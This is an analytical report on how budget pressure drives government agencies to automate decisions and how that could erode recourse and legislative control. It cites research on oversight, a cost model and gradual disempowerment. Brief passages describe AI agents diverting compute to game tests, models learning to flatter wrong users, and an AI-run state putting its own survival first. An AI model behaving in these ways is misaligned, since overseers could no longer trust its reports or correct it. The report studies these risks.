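# Cost-driven automation of government administration and the loss of political control

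## How elected governments control their administration, and what automation changes

Administrative automation is the use of software, with or without AI, to do work that officials used to do: sorting files, drafting letters, recommending results or deciding cases. It is at least sixty years old. Interest in it has grown since large language models, AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, became able to summarise case records and write to citizens. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) links this interest to money, since many welfare states face tight budgets and heavy debts, and the costs of public services are hard to hold down because they depend on human labour. Critics argue that automation bought to save money can weaken citizens' and legislators' control over the state, and that weaker control would make faulty AI systems more dangerous.

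### The chain from voters to caseworkers

Citizens of a democracy delegate nearly all the work of governing. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries, describes four stages of delegation: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Large agencies add another stage, from managers to the caseworkers who handle individual claims. In a presidential system like that of the United States, voters choose the legislature and the head of the executive separately, and both have some power over the agencies. At every stage, a principal hands over a task and relies on a delegate to do it.

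The delegate usually knows more about the task than the principal. The sociologist Max Weber thought this undid parliamentary rule, because officials keep their knowledge to themselves and a legislature that delegates to them has in effect abdicated. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, narrow this claim. Legislatures almost always keep some power to reward, punish or overrule an agency, so abdication happens only when legislators cannot tell the agency's helpful actions from its harmful ones. Legislators can check the agency's actions themselves, but that takes the time delegation was meant to save. They can also ask the agency, which may prefer to keep quiet, or an informed outsider, who may have reasons to mislead them.

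*The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, writing as McNollgast, 1999) distinguishes two ways policy can depart from what elected officials agreed in a statute. In "agency drift", the agency itself departs from the agreement. In "political drift", a politician with influence over the agency, such as a president or a committee chair, pulls it away from the agreement without passing a new law. Either kind can be hard to reverse. If the two houses of Congress and the president disagree, at least one of them may prefer the new policy and block the correction.

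Voters hold legislators to account through elections. Ministers in a parliamentary system need the continuing support of parliament, which also passes the statutes they work under and votes their budgets. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) explains that in continental Europe the principle of legality binds agencies to those statutes. Every administrative act needs a basis in law, the law must set a standard for the act's content, and the administration must apply the law. Auditors check the agencies' work. The Government Accountability Office (formerly the General Accounting Office) audits American agencies for Congress and investigates their performance when members ask it to. Each federal agency also has an Inspector General, whom the Federalist Society's *Oversight or Abdication* describes as its internal audit officer.

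Inside an agency, superiors sign off on decisions, and legal staff may review them before they go out. Other safeguards give the people affected by a decision recourse, meaning the practical ability to learn why the agency made it, challenge it and have it corrected. When an agency must give reasons, the claimant learns which facts and which rule to dispute. Dutch law requires agencies to hear formal objections, and a claimant whose objection fails can go to an administrative court without hiring a lawyer. Many countries also have an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the administration.

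Officials are a safeguard, although no statute lists them as one. Peterson gives the example of an executive who wants to use a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In a traditional bureaucracy, the executive must persuade many people to read the rules selectively and write justifications to match, and any of them may refuse or talk to the press.

### Fire alarms and procedures

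Legislators have little time to inspect agencies, but *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) argues that Congress controls the bureaucracy quite well without appearing to do much. For much of the twentieth century, scholars had taken the scarcity of inspections as a sign of neglect. The argument, which Magazinnik sets out step by step in the university lecture notes *The Bureaucracy*, distinguishes two kinds of oversight. In "police-patrol" oversight, legislators read documents, commission studies, make field visits and hold hearings on their own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they enable citizens and interest groups to watch agencies by giving them access to information, the right to challenge decisions in court and help with organising. Legislators who want re-election will prefer fire alarms, because other people spend the time and money on monitoring,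 and the problems that reach legislators are ones that voters care about and will give credit for solving. Legislators then learn of administrative failure through complaints, appeals and the press.

Alarms can be false. Lupia and McCubbins model this problem as a game in which an existing policy *sq* and an agency's proposal *o* are points on a line from 0 to 1. The legislature and an informant each want the outcome closest to their own preferred point. Only the informant knows where *o* lies, and reports that it is better or worse for the legislature than *sq*. Suppose that a third party exposes a lie with probability *v*, and that a liar then incurs a penalty *t*. The informant can never gain more from swinging the decision than the distance between the two policies, so it has no incentive to lie whenever |*o* − *sq*| ≤ *t* × *v*. Heavier penalties and better verification both widen the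 range in which legislators can believe the informant. They can also believe an informant who clearly wants the same outcome as they do. If an agency spent heavily to make a proposal, legislators can infer that it expects a large change, but they can't infer this from a proposal made at no expense.

Later research qualifies this account but does not overturn it. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive far more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed, and MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees spend considerable resources on monitoring. An alarm also works only if a legislator responds to it, and Hall and Miler (2008) point out that political scientists knew much more about the institutions of control than about when an individual legislator decides to step in. The weakness relevant to this report comes earlier, with the person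 who is supposed to raise the alarm. Someone who cannot find out why a payment stopped, or does not realise that it was a mistake, has little to report.

Legislators can also act in advance. *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, 1987) treats the rules an agency must follow in making decisions as a second form of control alongside oversight. The standard American example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Before an agency makes a rule, it must announce its plan and invite comments on a draft, and people harmed by the rule can sue. These steps are partly a matter of fairness, but they also make it harder for the agency to depart from the statute, because it must build a record that will survive in court. They also guarantee a hearing to the groups the statute was meant to serve. The same three scholars, writing as McNollgast, argue that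 Democrats in Congress accepted the Act when they did because they expected to lose the presidency and wanted to protect New Deal programmes from a hostile successor.

Procedures do not always favour the people legislators intended them to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of a reform of doctors' fees under Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, found that the agency responded more in the comment process to physicians who expected to lose income than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. The political scientist Rachel Potter, whose work Magazinnik sets against the fire-alarm theory, adds that agencies also act strategically, since they move first and can use procedural rules to bind themselves in ways that suit them. Even so, both forms of control require that somebody outside the agency can see what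 it decided and on what grounds.

### Discretion and its move to system designers

No statute can settle every case in advance, so officials have some discretion, meaning room to judge how a rule applies to a particular case. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that welfare workers, police officers and others who deal directly with the public make policy in practice through the routines they adopt to cope with uncertainty and pressure of work. Chang and Brewer (2022) stress that these officials also work under dense rules and constant demands from clients, which limit their discretion without removing it.

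Bovens and Zouridis describe how officials used that freedom in the Dutch student grants office before it had computers. Officials estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and telephoned students to ask how they were getting on. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to pay for an education. Officials could consider each student's circumstances, but they also had arbitrary power over people who needed the money.

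Software removed most of the officials' discretion. By the 1990s, the only officials at the agency who still weighed applications were the few who dealt with objections and appeals. Traffic fines were also automated after 1990. Cameras recorded the offence, a central computer issued the fine, and an official looked at the case only if the driver appealed. Prosecutors could previously reduce a fine when a driver proved that a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

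Bovens and Zouridis call the result a "system-level bureaucracy". In their account, discretion moved to the people who turn a statute into software: system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts. They decide what a vague term means in code, which definition of income to use and which databases to connect. For example, the designers of the student grant system had to interpret the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Unlike a caseworker's misjudgement, a designer's choice affects every claimant to whom the rule applies. Bovens and Zouridis therefore treat such choices as a form of lawmaking, and regard control over them as a question for politics more than for case-by-case legal review. Yet Dutch politicians approved the new regulations and the spending on computers without openly debating whether they wanted the change as a whole.

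To address this, Bovens and Zouridis propose that parliament should be able to check and adjust how its laws are translated into software, perhaps with the help of the national audit office. Agencies should also publish their decision trees, and hardship clauses should let people raise circumstances that the program doesn't account for. Bovens and Zouridis limit their claims to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law, and leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way.

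### Four degrees of automation

How much of its work an agency automates matters as much as whether it automates at all. One example is a housing benefit claim from a cleaner whose wages change from week to week with their hours.

| Degree | What the software does | What the official does |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter | Writes the letter that explains the result | Reads the file, decides the claim, checks the letter |
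| Recommending a result | Calculates her income and proposes an award or a refusal | Examines the file and adopts or rejects the proposal |
| Deciding with sign-off | Produces a finished decision | Approves it, or replaces it with a different one |
| Deciding alone | Produces the decision and sends it | Sees the claim only if she objects |

An override is an official's power to replace an automated result with a different one. An automated decision, in the strict sense, is one that takes effect without an official forming a judgement on the case. This always includes decisions a system makes alone, and it includes decisions an official signs off when the approval is a formality. You cannot tell from an organisation chart whether approval is a formality.

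The Dutch student grants office went from computerised record-keeping to automated decisions in about twenty years. Its first computers, in the mid-1960s, stored student records and printed officials' decisions. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed the decisions. Officials remained formally responsible for assessing each application, but according to Bovens and Zouridis they merely pressed a button to accept. After a new Student Finance Act in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided. Each step required the agency to standardise the work that came before it, which made the next step easier.

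Partly automating a decision is not necessarily safer than fully automating it. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on expert systems, programs that encode specialist rules, in comparable Dutch agencies. The legal quality of decisions rose strongly when the system supported the whole decision. Most errors occurred where its support was incomplete, because officials relied on it too heavily. The research covers one generation of software in one country, but it is evidence against the assumption that an official at the end of the process will catch what the program missed.

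### Rules, learned models and AI agents

The type of technology does not determine the degree of automation. Rule-based software was deciding Dutch grants on its own in the 1980s, while a far more advanced system may only draft letters. A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote, such as a points table or a debt formula. If the cleaner's claim fails because the program averages her wages over a year, a lawyer with access to the program can find the line where someone set that period and contest it.

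A learned model, such as a large language model, gets its behavior from training on data, so nobody has written a rule for the cleaner's case that a court could read. Peterson observes that such models are probabilistic and can fail in opaque ways, so an agency bound by law must combine them with thresholds, rules for exceptions, requirements to give reasons, and records that a reviewer can check. Part of the discretion that had moved from caseworkers to designers then moves to the training data and to choices that an outside supplier may have made.

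An AI agent is a learned model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes an assistant that could guide someone through an application for a housing subsidy by interpreting what they write, retrieving the relevant data, filling in the forms and submitting them. A similar system at the agency could check a claim against other records and settle it if the case looked routine.

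Wuttke and colleagues analyse all such uses as delegation, with the AI system as the delegate. The comparison is imperfect because a human delegate may shirk out of self-interest, whereas an AI system, in their account, has no intentions, and its output departs from the principal's goals because of biased data, errors in the model's specification or badly defined objectives. AI safety researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people responsible for it intend. Wuttke and colleagues also expect this delegation to be hard to reverse, because an agency that has replaced its experts with software no longer has people who can do the work.

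### The argument in five steps

The argument that links these matters applies both to benefit claims and to political functions, the work of deciding whose interests count. Kulveit and colleagues have made a related case about states as a whole.

1. **Budgets push agencies to delegate.** Agencies short of money and staff hand benefits decisions, casework and drafting to automated systems, much as companies do to cut costs.
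2. **Delegation reaches political functions.** The same habit spreads from routine cases to making rules, weighing responses to public consultations and advising ministers on policy.
3. **Recourse weakens.** People find it harder to learn why the state decided against them, to challenge the decision and to have it corrected.
4. **Legislative control weakens.** Elected legislators receive fewer usable complaints and can call on fewer officials who know the cases. They lose some of their ability to set what the administration does, find out whether it does it, and change it.
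5. **These losses make misaligned AI more harmful.** An AI system that pursues the wrong thing inside the state does more damage, and does it for longer, when neither citizens nor legislators can detect the fault and put it right. The extreme outcome is political disempowerment, in which citizens and their representatives can no longer change what the state does, even if elections continue.

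## Theory: why tight budgets lead agencies to delegate decisions

The argument starts from the claim that agencies hand decisions to software for much the same reasons as companies do. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over society without any sudden AI takeover, argues that companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind rivals that give AI systems more authority, and might eventually be unable to compete.

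Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of checking the result hardly falls because it depends on human time. A firm that checks everything gives up much of the saving. When thorough checking is too expensive, a firm can rationally release unchecked work, since other people bear part of the risk.

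A benefits office has no competitors that could drive it out of business. Claimants can't take their housing benefit claims to another government, so an office that decides every claim by hand will still be open next year. If agencies delegate decisions as companies do, something other than competition must be pushing them to do so.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest three incentives for states to adopt AI: rivalry with other states, the lower long-run cost of AI systems, and leaders' preference for administrators who do not resist them. Rivalry bears mainly on defence, diplomacy and economic planning, and a slow housing office probably does not weaken a country abroad. The preference for obedient administrators is a political motive that only some governments have. Cost is the incentive that applies to an ordinary agency, since few agencies have enough money to ignore a cheaper method, though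 Kulveit and colleagues add that the systems may be expensive to introduce.

### Budgets in place of competitors

An agency that gets more claimants often has to serve them on the same budget, whereas a firm that gets more customers also gets more revenue. Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, explained why such a budget tends to fall short even when nobody wastes it. In his two-sector model, output per hour of labour grows at a steady rate *r* in one sector, such as manufacturing, and stays constant in the other, which includes many public services. Wages rise at the rate *r* in both, because workers would otherwise leave the sector that paid less. Higher output per hour offsets the higher wages in manufacturing, so the cost of each unit stays the same. In the other sector, unit cost rises with wages, in proportion to *e*^(*rt*), where *t* is time. If wages rise by 2%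 a year, a service that takes the same hours of work costs about 22% more after ten years.

Baumol applied this theory to American cities. Mayors came to office promising reform, blamed the deficit on inefficiency and corruption, and were puzzled when removing both did not produce the money they needed. IPPR's *Rethinking public sector productivity* uses the same theory to caution Scottish politicians who talk as if any government with enough will could achieve large productivity gains.

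The theory depends on whether people value the labour itself. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours went into making it, but someone who goes to hear a horn quintet wants all five players. Casework falls between the two. A benefits claimant mostly wants the right payment on time, however long the official spends on it, but if she has to explain that she missed a deadline because her child was in hospital, she also needs an official's attention. A finance ministry facing rising costs in nursing, teaching and benefits administration could reasonably expect software to save the most in benefits administration, because for much of that work people care only about the result.

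Caseloads can also rise faster than wages. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) documents 84 cases in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in the number or complexity of requests to the public's use of AI. Some German social courts largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. These cases can't establish that AI caused the surges, and some surges began before ChatGPT was released, but an overloaded office has to deal with the requests whatever caused them.

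A hiring freeze differs from a tight budget because it limits posts as well as money. An agency under a freeze can't hire another official, even if she would save more than her salary by preventing mistakes. It may still be able to buy software with money from a different part of its budget.

Ministers also press agencies to save money. Debt exceeds annual output in most rich economies, according to Reuters' *What AI windfall?* (2026), and ageing populations, interest payments and defence are likely to push it higher. Britain's 2025 Spending Review promised a large investment in AI and digital public services, and Parker notes in *Measuring up* that government estimates of potential savings informed the decision. Once a finance ministry has built such an estimate into its plans, the agency has to make the savings even if the software works less well than expected.

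The economist William Niskanen argued in a 1971 book that heads of departments try to enlarge their budgets, which bring them power and prestige. If so, they would not welcome software that shrank their departments. This is a good objection to any theory that agencies automate because they like saving money, but it is weaker where a finance ministry sets the budget and the department must live within it. In the model below, "the agency" means whoever has to make the budget balance.

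Budget pressure probably acts more slowly than competition, because an agency can run a backlog for years and a firm can't run losses for as long. It may also do less to correct bad delegation. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as scoring well on a test without solving the problem. When the agents divert more, firms need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable. Because the agents in the model care partly about profit, they return some of the capacity to useful work. This restraint weakens if diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. The restraint is theoretical and depends on prices and profits, whereas a benefits office earns no profit from a correct decision and can count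 closed cases even when they were decided wrongly.

### An illustrative model of the choice

The following model uses round figures that describe no real agency. Let *h* be the cost of having an official decide a case and *a* the cost of having software do it. Officials get a share *e_h* of cases wrong and the software a share *e_a*. People appeal a share *p* of the errors, and each appeal costs the agency *k*. An agency that considers only its own costs prefers automation when:

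*a* + *e_a* × *p* × *k* < *h* + *e_h* × *p* × *k*

Suppose an official costs $40 per case and makes errors in 3% of cases, while software costs $1 per case and makes errors in 8%. People appeal 5% of the errors, and each appeal costs the agency $500. Each error costs the citizen $2,000, for example in rent arrears and borrowing. The last column of the table shows a better system, which makes errors in 2% of cases.

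| Average cost per case | Officials, 3% errors | Software, 8% errors | Software, 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding the case | $40.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Handling appeals | $0.75 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| **Agency's total** | **$40.75** | **$3.00** | **$1.50** |
| Citizens' losses | $60.00 | $160.00 | $40.00 |
| **Combined total** | **$100.75** | **$163.00** | **$41.50** |

The less accurate software saves the agency $37.75 per case but costs citizens an extra $100, so the combined cost rises from $100.75 to $163.

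One might expect appeals to deter the agency, since the software makes more errors for people to appeal. To find the appeal rate at which the two methods cost the agency the same, set the two sides of the inequality equal and collect the terms that contain *p*:

(*e_a* − *e_h*) × *p* × *k* = *h* − *a*

*p* = (*h* − *a*) / ((*e_a* − *e_h*) × *k*)

With these figures, *p* is $39 divided by $25, or 156%. If each error leads to at most one appeal, the appeal rate can't exceed 100%, so officials would cost more even if people appealed every error. If an appeal costs the agency $1,500, the break-even rate falls to 52%, which is possible but still more than ten times the assumed rate of 5%. At the assumed rate, each appeal would have to cost $15,600 to cancel the saving.

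AI could raise the appeal rate by making appeals easier to write. Schmitz and colleagues report that claimants in the German social courts now respond more often to refusals with large sums at stake, although there is no evidence that they win more often. In the model, if people appealed half of all errors, an automated decision would cost the agency $21 and an official's decision $47.50, so the agency would still automate. It would also have a new reason to discourage appeals, because cutting the rate back to 5% would save it $18 per case. Governments responded to 14 of the 84 surges by making requests harder to submit, and fees and similar obstacles deter poor and vulnerable people most.

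A ruling that covers many people at once would raise the cost of automation more than individual appeals do. Suppose all the software's errors come from one faulty rule and a court orders the agency to correct every affected case, at $500 each. The automated cost then rises to $41 per case, slightly more than the $40.75 for officials. An agency that expected such a ruling would have a reason to test the software before using it, though the manager who made the saving may have left the job before the court ruled.

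The model leaves out the price of building the software and treats every error as equally harmful. It also leaves out the benefit money that an agency keeps when it wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up. Wrong decisions also create work when people telephone, apply again or turn to another public service for help. Jeffery (2026) presents AI as a way to cut the cost of government in *Modernisation not austerity*, an opinion piece for the website ConservativeHome, but concedes that past savings have reappeared elsewhere in the system through delay, complexity and "failure demand", the extra work a service creates by failing to meet a need the first time. If the same agency does that work, the cost belongs in *k* and makes automation less attractive, but if a homelessness charity or a hospital does it, the cost won't appear in the agency's accounts.

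A fixed budget can force managers to automate decisions even when they would rather keep their officials. Suppose the agency has $4.075 million, exactly enough for officials to decide 100,000 claims, and claims rise to 120,000. Officials would need $4.89 million to decide them all. Moving about 21,600 claims to the software brings the cost back within the budget, but the next rise in wages or claims will require another transfer.

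### When the software makes fewer errors

The result for citizens reverses if automation is more accurate than officials. With an error rate of 2%, the software reduces the combined cost from $100.75 to $41.50, and keeping the officials would cost citizens an avoidable $20 per case. Automation also saves money on appeals, since officials generate more of them. The break-even formula gives a negative number, so officials are more expensive at every appeal rate.

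Automation can be worthwhile without being more accurate. It is so much cheaper in this example that the combined cost falls as long as the software's error rate stays below about 4.9%. The model therefore doesn't justify objecting to every increase in errors, unless one thinks a wrong decision does harm that money can't measure.

The agency can't reliably tell from its own costs whether a system is harmful or beneficial. It pays $3 per case with the harmful system and $1.50 with the beneficial one, compared with $40.75 for officials, so it has a strong reason to buy either. To tell them apart, it must measure error rates, including errors that nobody appeals, which requires paying officials to re-examine a sample of finished cases.

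### Why sign-off becomes a formality

An agency might try to avoid the problem by having an official approve each automated decision. This works only if the official has time to examine the case, but the agency automated to save officials' time. A reviewer who caught every software error would save the agency $2 per case in appeals. If the $40 in the model buys an hour of work, an agency counting only its own costs should pay for at most three minutes of review per case, and less if the reviewer misses any errors. If it also counted citizens' losses, perfect review would be worth $162 per case, or about four hours of work.

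An official's approval may also help the agency satisfy a legal requirement that a human being decide. The cheapest way to meet that requirement is to keep the official's signature but cut the time spent on review. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the result "fictional human oversight", in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment.

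*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), which proposes a design for organisations that use AI agents, includes a worked budget that gives managers a financial incentive to cut supervision. Automation saves €1,689,038 in staff costs before deductions. Supervision costs 20% of this, or €337,808. Errors cost another €101,342, assuming that 3% of automated actions are wrong and each wrong action costs twice as much as the human work it replaced. Halving supervision would save about €169,000, and the error rate could rise from 3% to 8% before the organisation lost money on the change. These assumptions still need validation, but any budget in which supervision costs much more than errors will create the same incentive.

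Reviewers face a similar calculation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how often to delegate a task to AI and how much effort to spend checking the output. The worker gains from success and loses from failure and from the effort itself. Each additional minute of checking finds fewer errors than the last. In the basic model, the worker does best by delegating either everything or nothing. A small difference in the ability to spot errors can therefore determine whether a worker does the task or delegates it, or whether they check the output or accept it unread. This can happen even if the worker is neither lazy nor too trusting of machines. Limited time may make it impossible to check thoroughly or do the task by hand, which pushes the worker further towards delegating with little checking.

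Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data using one clinician's readings of 38 patient cases. The clinician matched the experts in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help, but took about a third less time with it. A difference of two cases out of 38 proves nothing about AI assistance, but an office that measured only speed would record an improvement. Experiments with officials test more directly how far reviewers defer to automated advice.

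Officials may also have a limited number of chances to override a result. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) treats overrides as a limited stock that an official must spread over a period. The official uses one only when the expected benefit exceeds a threshold, which depends on how many overrides and how much time are left. In the service records the study analyses, overrides changed as places became available, which fits this account. Under such a limit, an official may knowingly accept a moderately bad recommendation to save an override for a worse one.

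The supply of competent reviewers may also shrink over several years. Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine work, so an organisation that automates its junior posts stops training the people who would later check the software. In a benefits office, an official who can spot a problem in the cleaner's file has usually read hundreds of ordinary files.

Agencies could protect review by rewarding visible checking, which makes workers check more in a model by Huang and colleagues. They could also set a minimum budget for reviewing safety-critical decisions and give reviewers access to the original evidence, as *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* proposes. Either measure would reduce the savings that justified the software.

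### The case that savings improve service

Supporters of administrative automation start from the same shortage of money and staff. Slow decisions harm people too, and a claimant who waits three months for a correct payment may lose her home before it arrives. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024), which estimates how far AI could help automate 143 million British government transactions, points out that bureaucracy takes up citizens' time as well as officials'. It also says that the general opportunity is clearer than which parts of government would produce the savings.

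Paul Decker, the head of the research organisation Mathematica, argues in FedScoop's *AI can help government work better — if we use it wisely* that AI can improve public services. Eligibility workers spend hours reading blurred photographs of pay stubs and typing the same details into several systems. Decker imagines an "eligibility copilot" that would extract the information, check it against the rules and pass on the cases that need judgement, while the caseworker stayed in control. In King County, Washington, officials estimate that AI cut the time needed to redact personal information in a property tax exemption application from 30 minutes to under five seconds. That task involves no decision about who gets the exemption, so it is good evidence for automating clerical work but little evidence about automating judgement.

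Critics of automation sometimes underestimate this argument. In the model, suppose that 80,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims are routine, and that software decides them for $120,000 in total with an error rate of 2%. If the agency keeps its whole budget of $4.075 million, it has almost $198 for each of the 20,000 difficult claims, nearly five times as much as before. With that money, an official could telephone the cleaner, look at a year of payslips and ask about the missed deadline.

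Officials can spend the time that automation saves on difficult cases only if the agency keeps the money. The AAM/5C model separates the net saving from the part that an organisation can turn into cash within the year, and leaves the size of that part to management. Extra time for difficult cases is a real benefit, but it doesn't reduce spending. A minister who has promised a lower wage bill must cut posts, which removes the saved hours. The same software can therefore support better casework in one agency and nominal review in another, depending on what each agency agreed about its budget before installing it.

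### Brakes on delegation and alternatives to it

Public bodies also face obstacles to automation that firms can more often avoid. Unions can oppose job cuts, courts can stop an agency from using a system that breaches the law, and voters can remove a government whose savings have hurt them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) notes that government algorithms often meet public scepticism and resistance, because people don't want inflexible systems to make important decisions about their lives. Schmitz and colleagues add that the law often prevents automated government decision-making. Governments brought in AI tools in response to 21 of the 84 surges, and the vast majority of those tools handled one step of a process. Automation has been slower and more partial than we would expect if governments were simply racing to cut costs.

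An agency can also respond to a tight budget without automating. It can let the queue grow, charge a fee or require an appointment in person, and a legislature can narrow eligibility or reduce the benefit. Schmitz and colleagues find that putting obstacles in people's way is usually much faster than adding capacity, which may require new law and years of investment. Budget pressure explains why an agency looks for a cheaper alternative to having an official give each case full attention. Whether it chooses software depends on what the law permits and whether a usable system is available, and a growing backlog can make an imperfect system seem good enough.

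## Theory: how automated administration could weaken political control and compound misalignment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that popular control of government has always depended on more than formal powers. States also serve people because they can't function without them, and AI could remove that need. Voters and legislators could therefore lose power over an agency that automates most of its decisions to stay within its budget, even if elections still take place, the statutes don't change, and ministers can still give the agency orders.

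### Why states need their citizens

A modern state depends on its citizens to pay taxes, serve as soldiers, work in its administration and generally obey the law. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence made governments more inclusive. A government that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security services and has to consider the risk of an uprising or a coup.

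Kulveit and colleagues give the "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, as an example of a state that needs its people less. Its government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to drift the same way. The analogy is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions may survive the new income. However, Norway still needed people to run its government, whereas the state Kulveit and colleagues have in mind would need people for neither money nor staff.

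The state could stop needing caseworkers much sooner than it could stop needing workers' taxes. It could replace caseworkers one office at a time, but it would stop needing workers' taxes only if AI did a large part of the work in the whole economy, which no benefits office can bring about. The case against administrative automation therefore rests mainly on the loss of officials.

Cost plays a small part in this theory. Of the three incentives described earlier, only administrative efficiency concerns saving money, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss it mostly in terms of speed and consistency, with one sentence on cost. Their account explains how automation could weaken political control, but anyone who argues that tight budgets create this danger needs other evidence that governments automate to save money.

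The motive also affects which posts disappear first. An agency that wants to save wages will start where many officials do similar work, such as benefits processing. A ruler who wants obedience will start with police, prosecutors and intelligence officers, because he could lose power if they refused his orders. A government that only wanted to save money would probably automate those posts later, but a future ruler would inherit whatever systems it had paid for.

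Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. Under "relative disempowerment", public services may improve and people still vote, but politicians rely on AI systems to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing law. Oversight boards still meet, but can't follow what the systems are doing. Under "absolute disempowerment", the state puts its own survival first, treats human participation as a security risk, and governs by rules that people can't understand without help from AI. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice, because someone whose housing benefit arrives on time has little reason to ask who could still change the rules.

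If AI displaced workers, supporting them from taxes on AI profits could further weaken political control. Citizens would depend on the state for income, and the state would no longer need to raise its revenue from them. The benefits agency would have great power over people who had nothing else to live on.

### Officials who can refuse

An official can question an unlawful order, refuse to carry it out or tell a journalist about it. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that this check depends on differences among officials. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who holds that officials' different moral outlooks correct and complement each other, as when one caseworker's watch for fraud balances another's concern about hardship. If one AI system replaced many officials, that variety would shrink, and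 Schmitz and Bryson think the state could then become much less able to resist bouts of extreme policy, even those with a legitimate mandate.

The number of officials a plan needs also affects the chance that someone exposes it. Suppose a minister wants to cut benefits in districts that voted against the government, and each official who has to take part has a 5% chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others. If the plan needs fifty officials, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, even though almost all of them would keep quiet. If software does the casework and the plan needs only three people, the chance falls to about 14%.

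It is generous to assume that officials decide independently whether to refuse an order, because fear can stop a whole office from objecting. Officials may also refuse for bad reasons, for example by delaying a reform that voters chose but they dislike, so bureaucracies discourage refusal. Weber's ideal official carries out an order as if it agreed with his own convictions, and Schmitz and Bryson describe how civil servants accept limits on their freedom of action in return for job security and protection from blame. The power to refuse is most valuable against plainly unlawful orders, and nobody knows how often today's officials would use it.

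Peterson calls such resistance irregular, but expects that a single dissenting official would be less likely to interrupt abuse carried out through software. Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and tests of model behaviour give some indication of whether the systems would do so. But the refusals would all come from one model, which a government could replace with far less publicity than dismissing fifty officials would attract.

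### What reaches the people in charge

Officials also tell their superiors what is going on. Wuttke and colleagues group the difficulties of controlling an AI delegate into assessability, dependency and contestability. A minister may be unable to assess how a complex system reached its decisions. An agency becomes dependent on the system as it lets go of the staff who could take the work back. If claimants have no clear way to contest a decision, the minister also loses a source of information about what to correct. They describe a possible "failure by success", in which a government loses control of a system because the system performs well enough to rely on.

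Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, finds a precedent in imperial China. Emperors had the final say but could not read every report from such a large territory, so they relied on others to select and prepare the documents. Niu distinguishes the right to decide (*auctoritas*) from the practical capacity to govern by processing information (*potestas*), and argues that the people who controlled the documents gained that capacity while the emperor kept the right to decide.

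After the An Lushan rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. Over time the eunuchs gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others, and so influenced which problems the emperor treated as urgent, sometimes without needing to falsify anything. Software that selects the case files for a minister's briefing has a similar influence, as does a model that drafts the briefing if approving the draft takes five minutes and checking it against the files takes a week.

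Reporting can also fail when everyone knows the truth. At the earlier Qin court, the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. Some officials agreed with him, some kept silent, and he later prosecuted those who had said it was a deer. Niu compares this to a common way of training AI models, which rewards answers that human raters prefer and can teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. The comparison is loose, since Zhao Gao was testing the court's loyalty, whereas a model can learn to flatter without anyone intending it. In either case, a minister who asks whether her reform is working may be told what she wants to hear.

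Niu focuses on when a failure becomes visible enough for the public to dispute it. An efficient digital administration may handle its errors internally, so that fewer reach the public even if just as many occur. In Niu's comparison across countries from 2016 to 2024, greater state capacity and digitalisation were associated with fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of AI activity. This fits the theory, but capable states may also simply make fewer mistakes. A count of public incidents can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, and Niu offers the comparison only as a test of plausibility. Distinguishing between them would require re-examining closed cases, which an agency also needs to do to measure its own errors.

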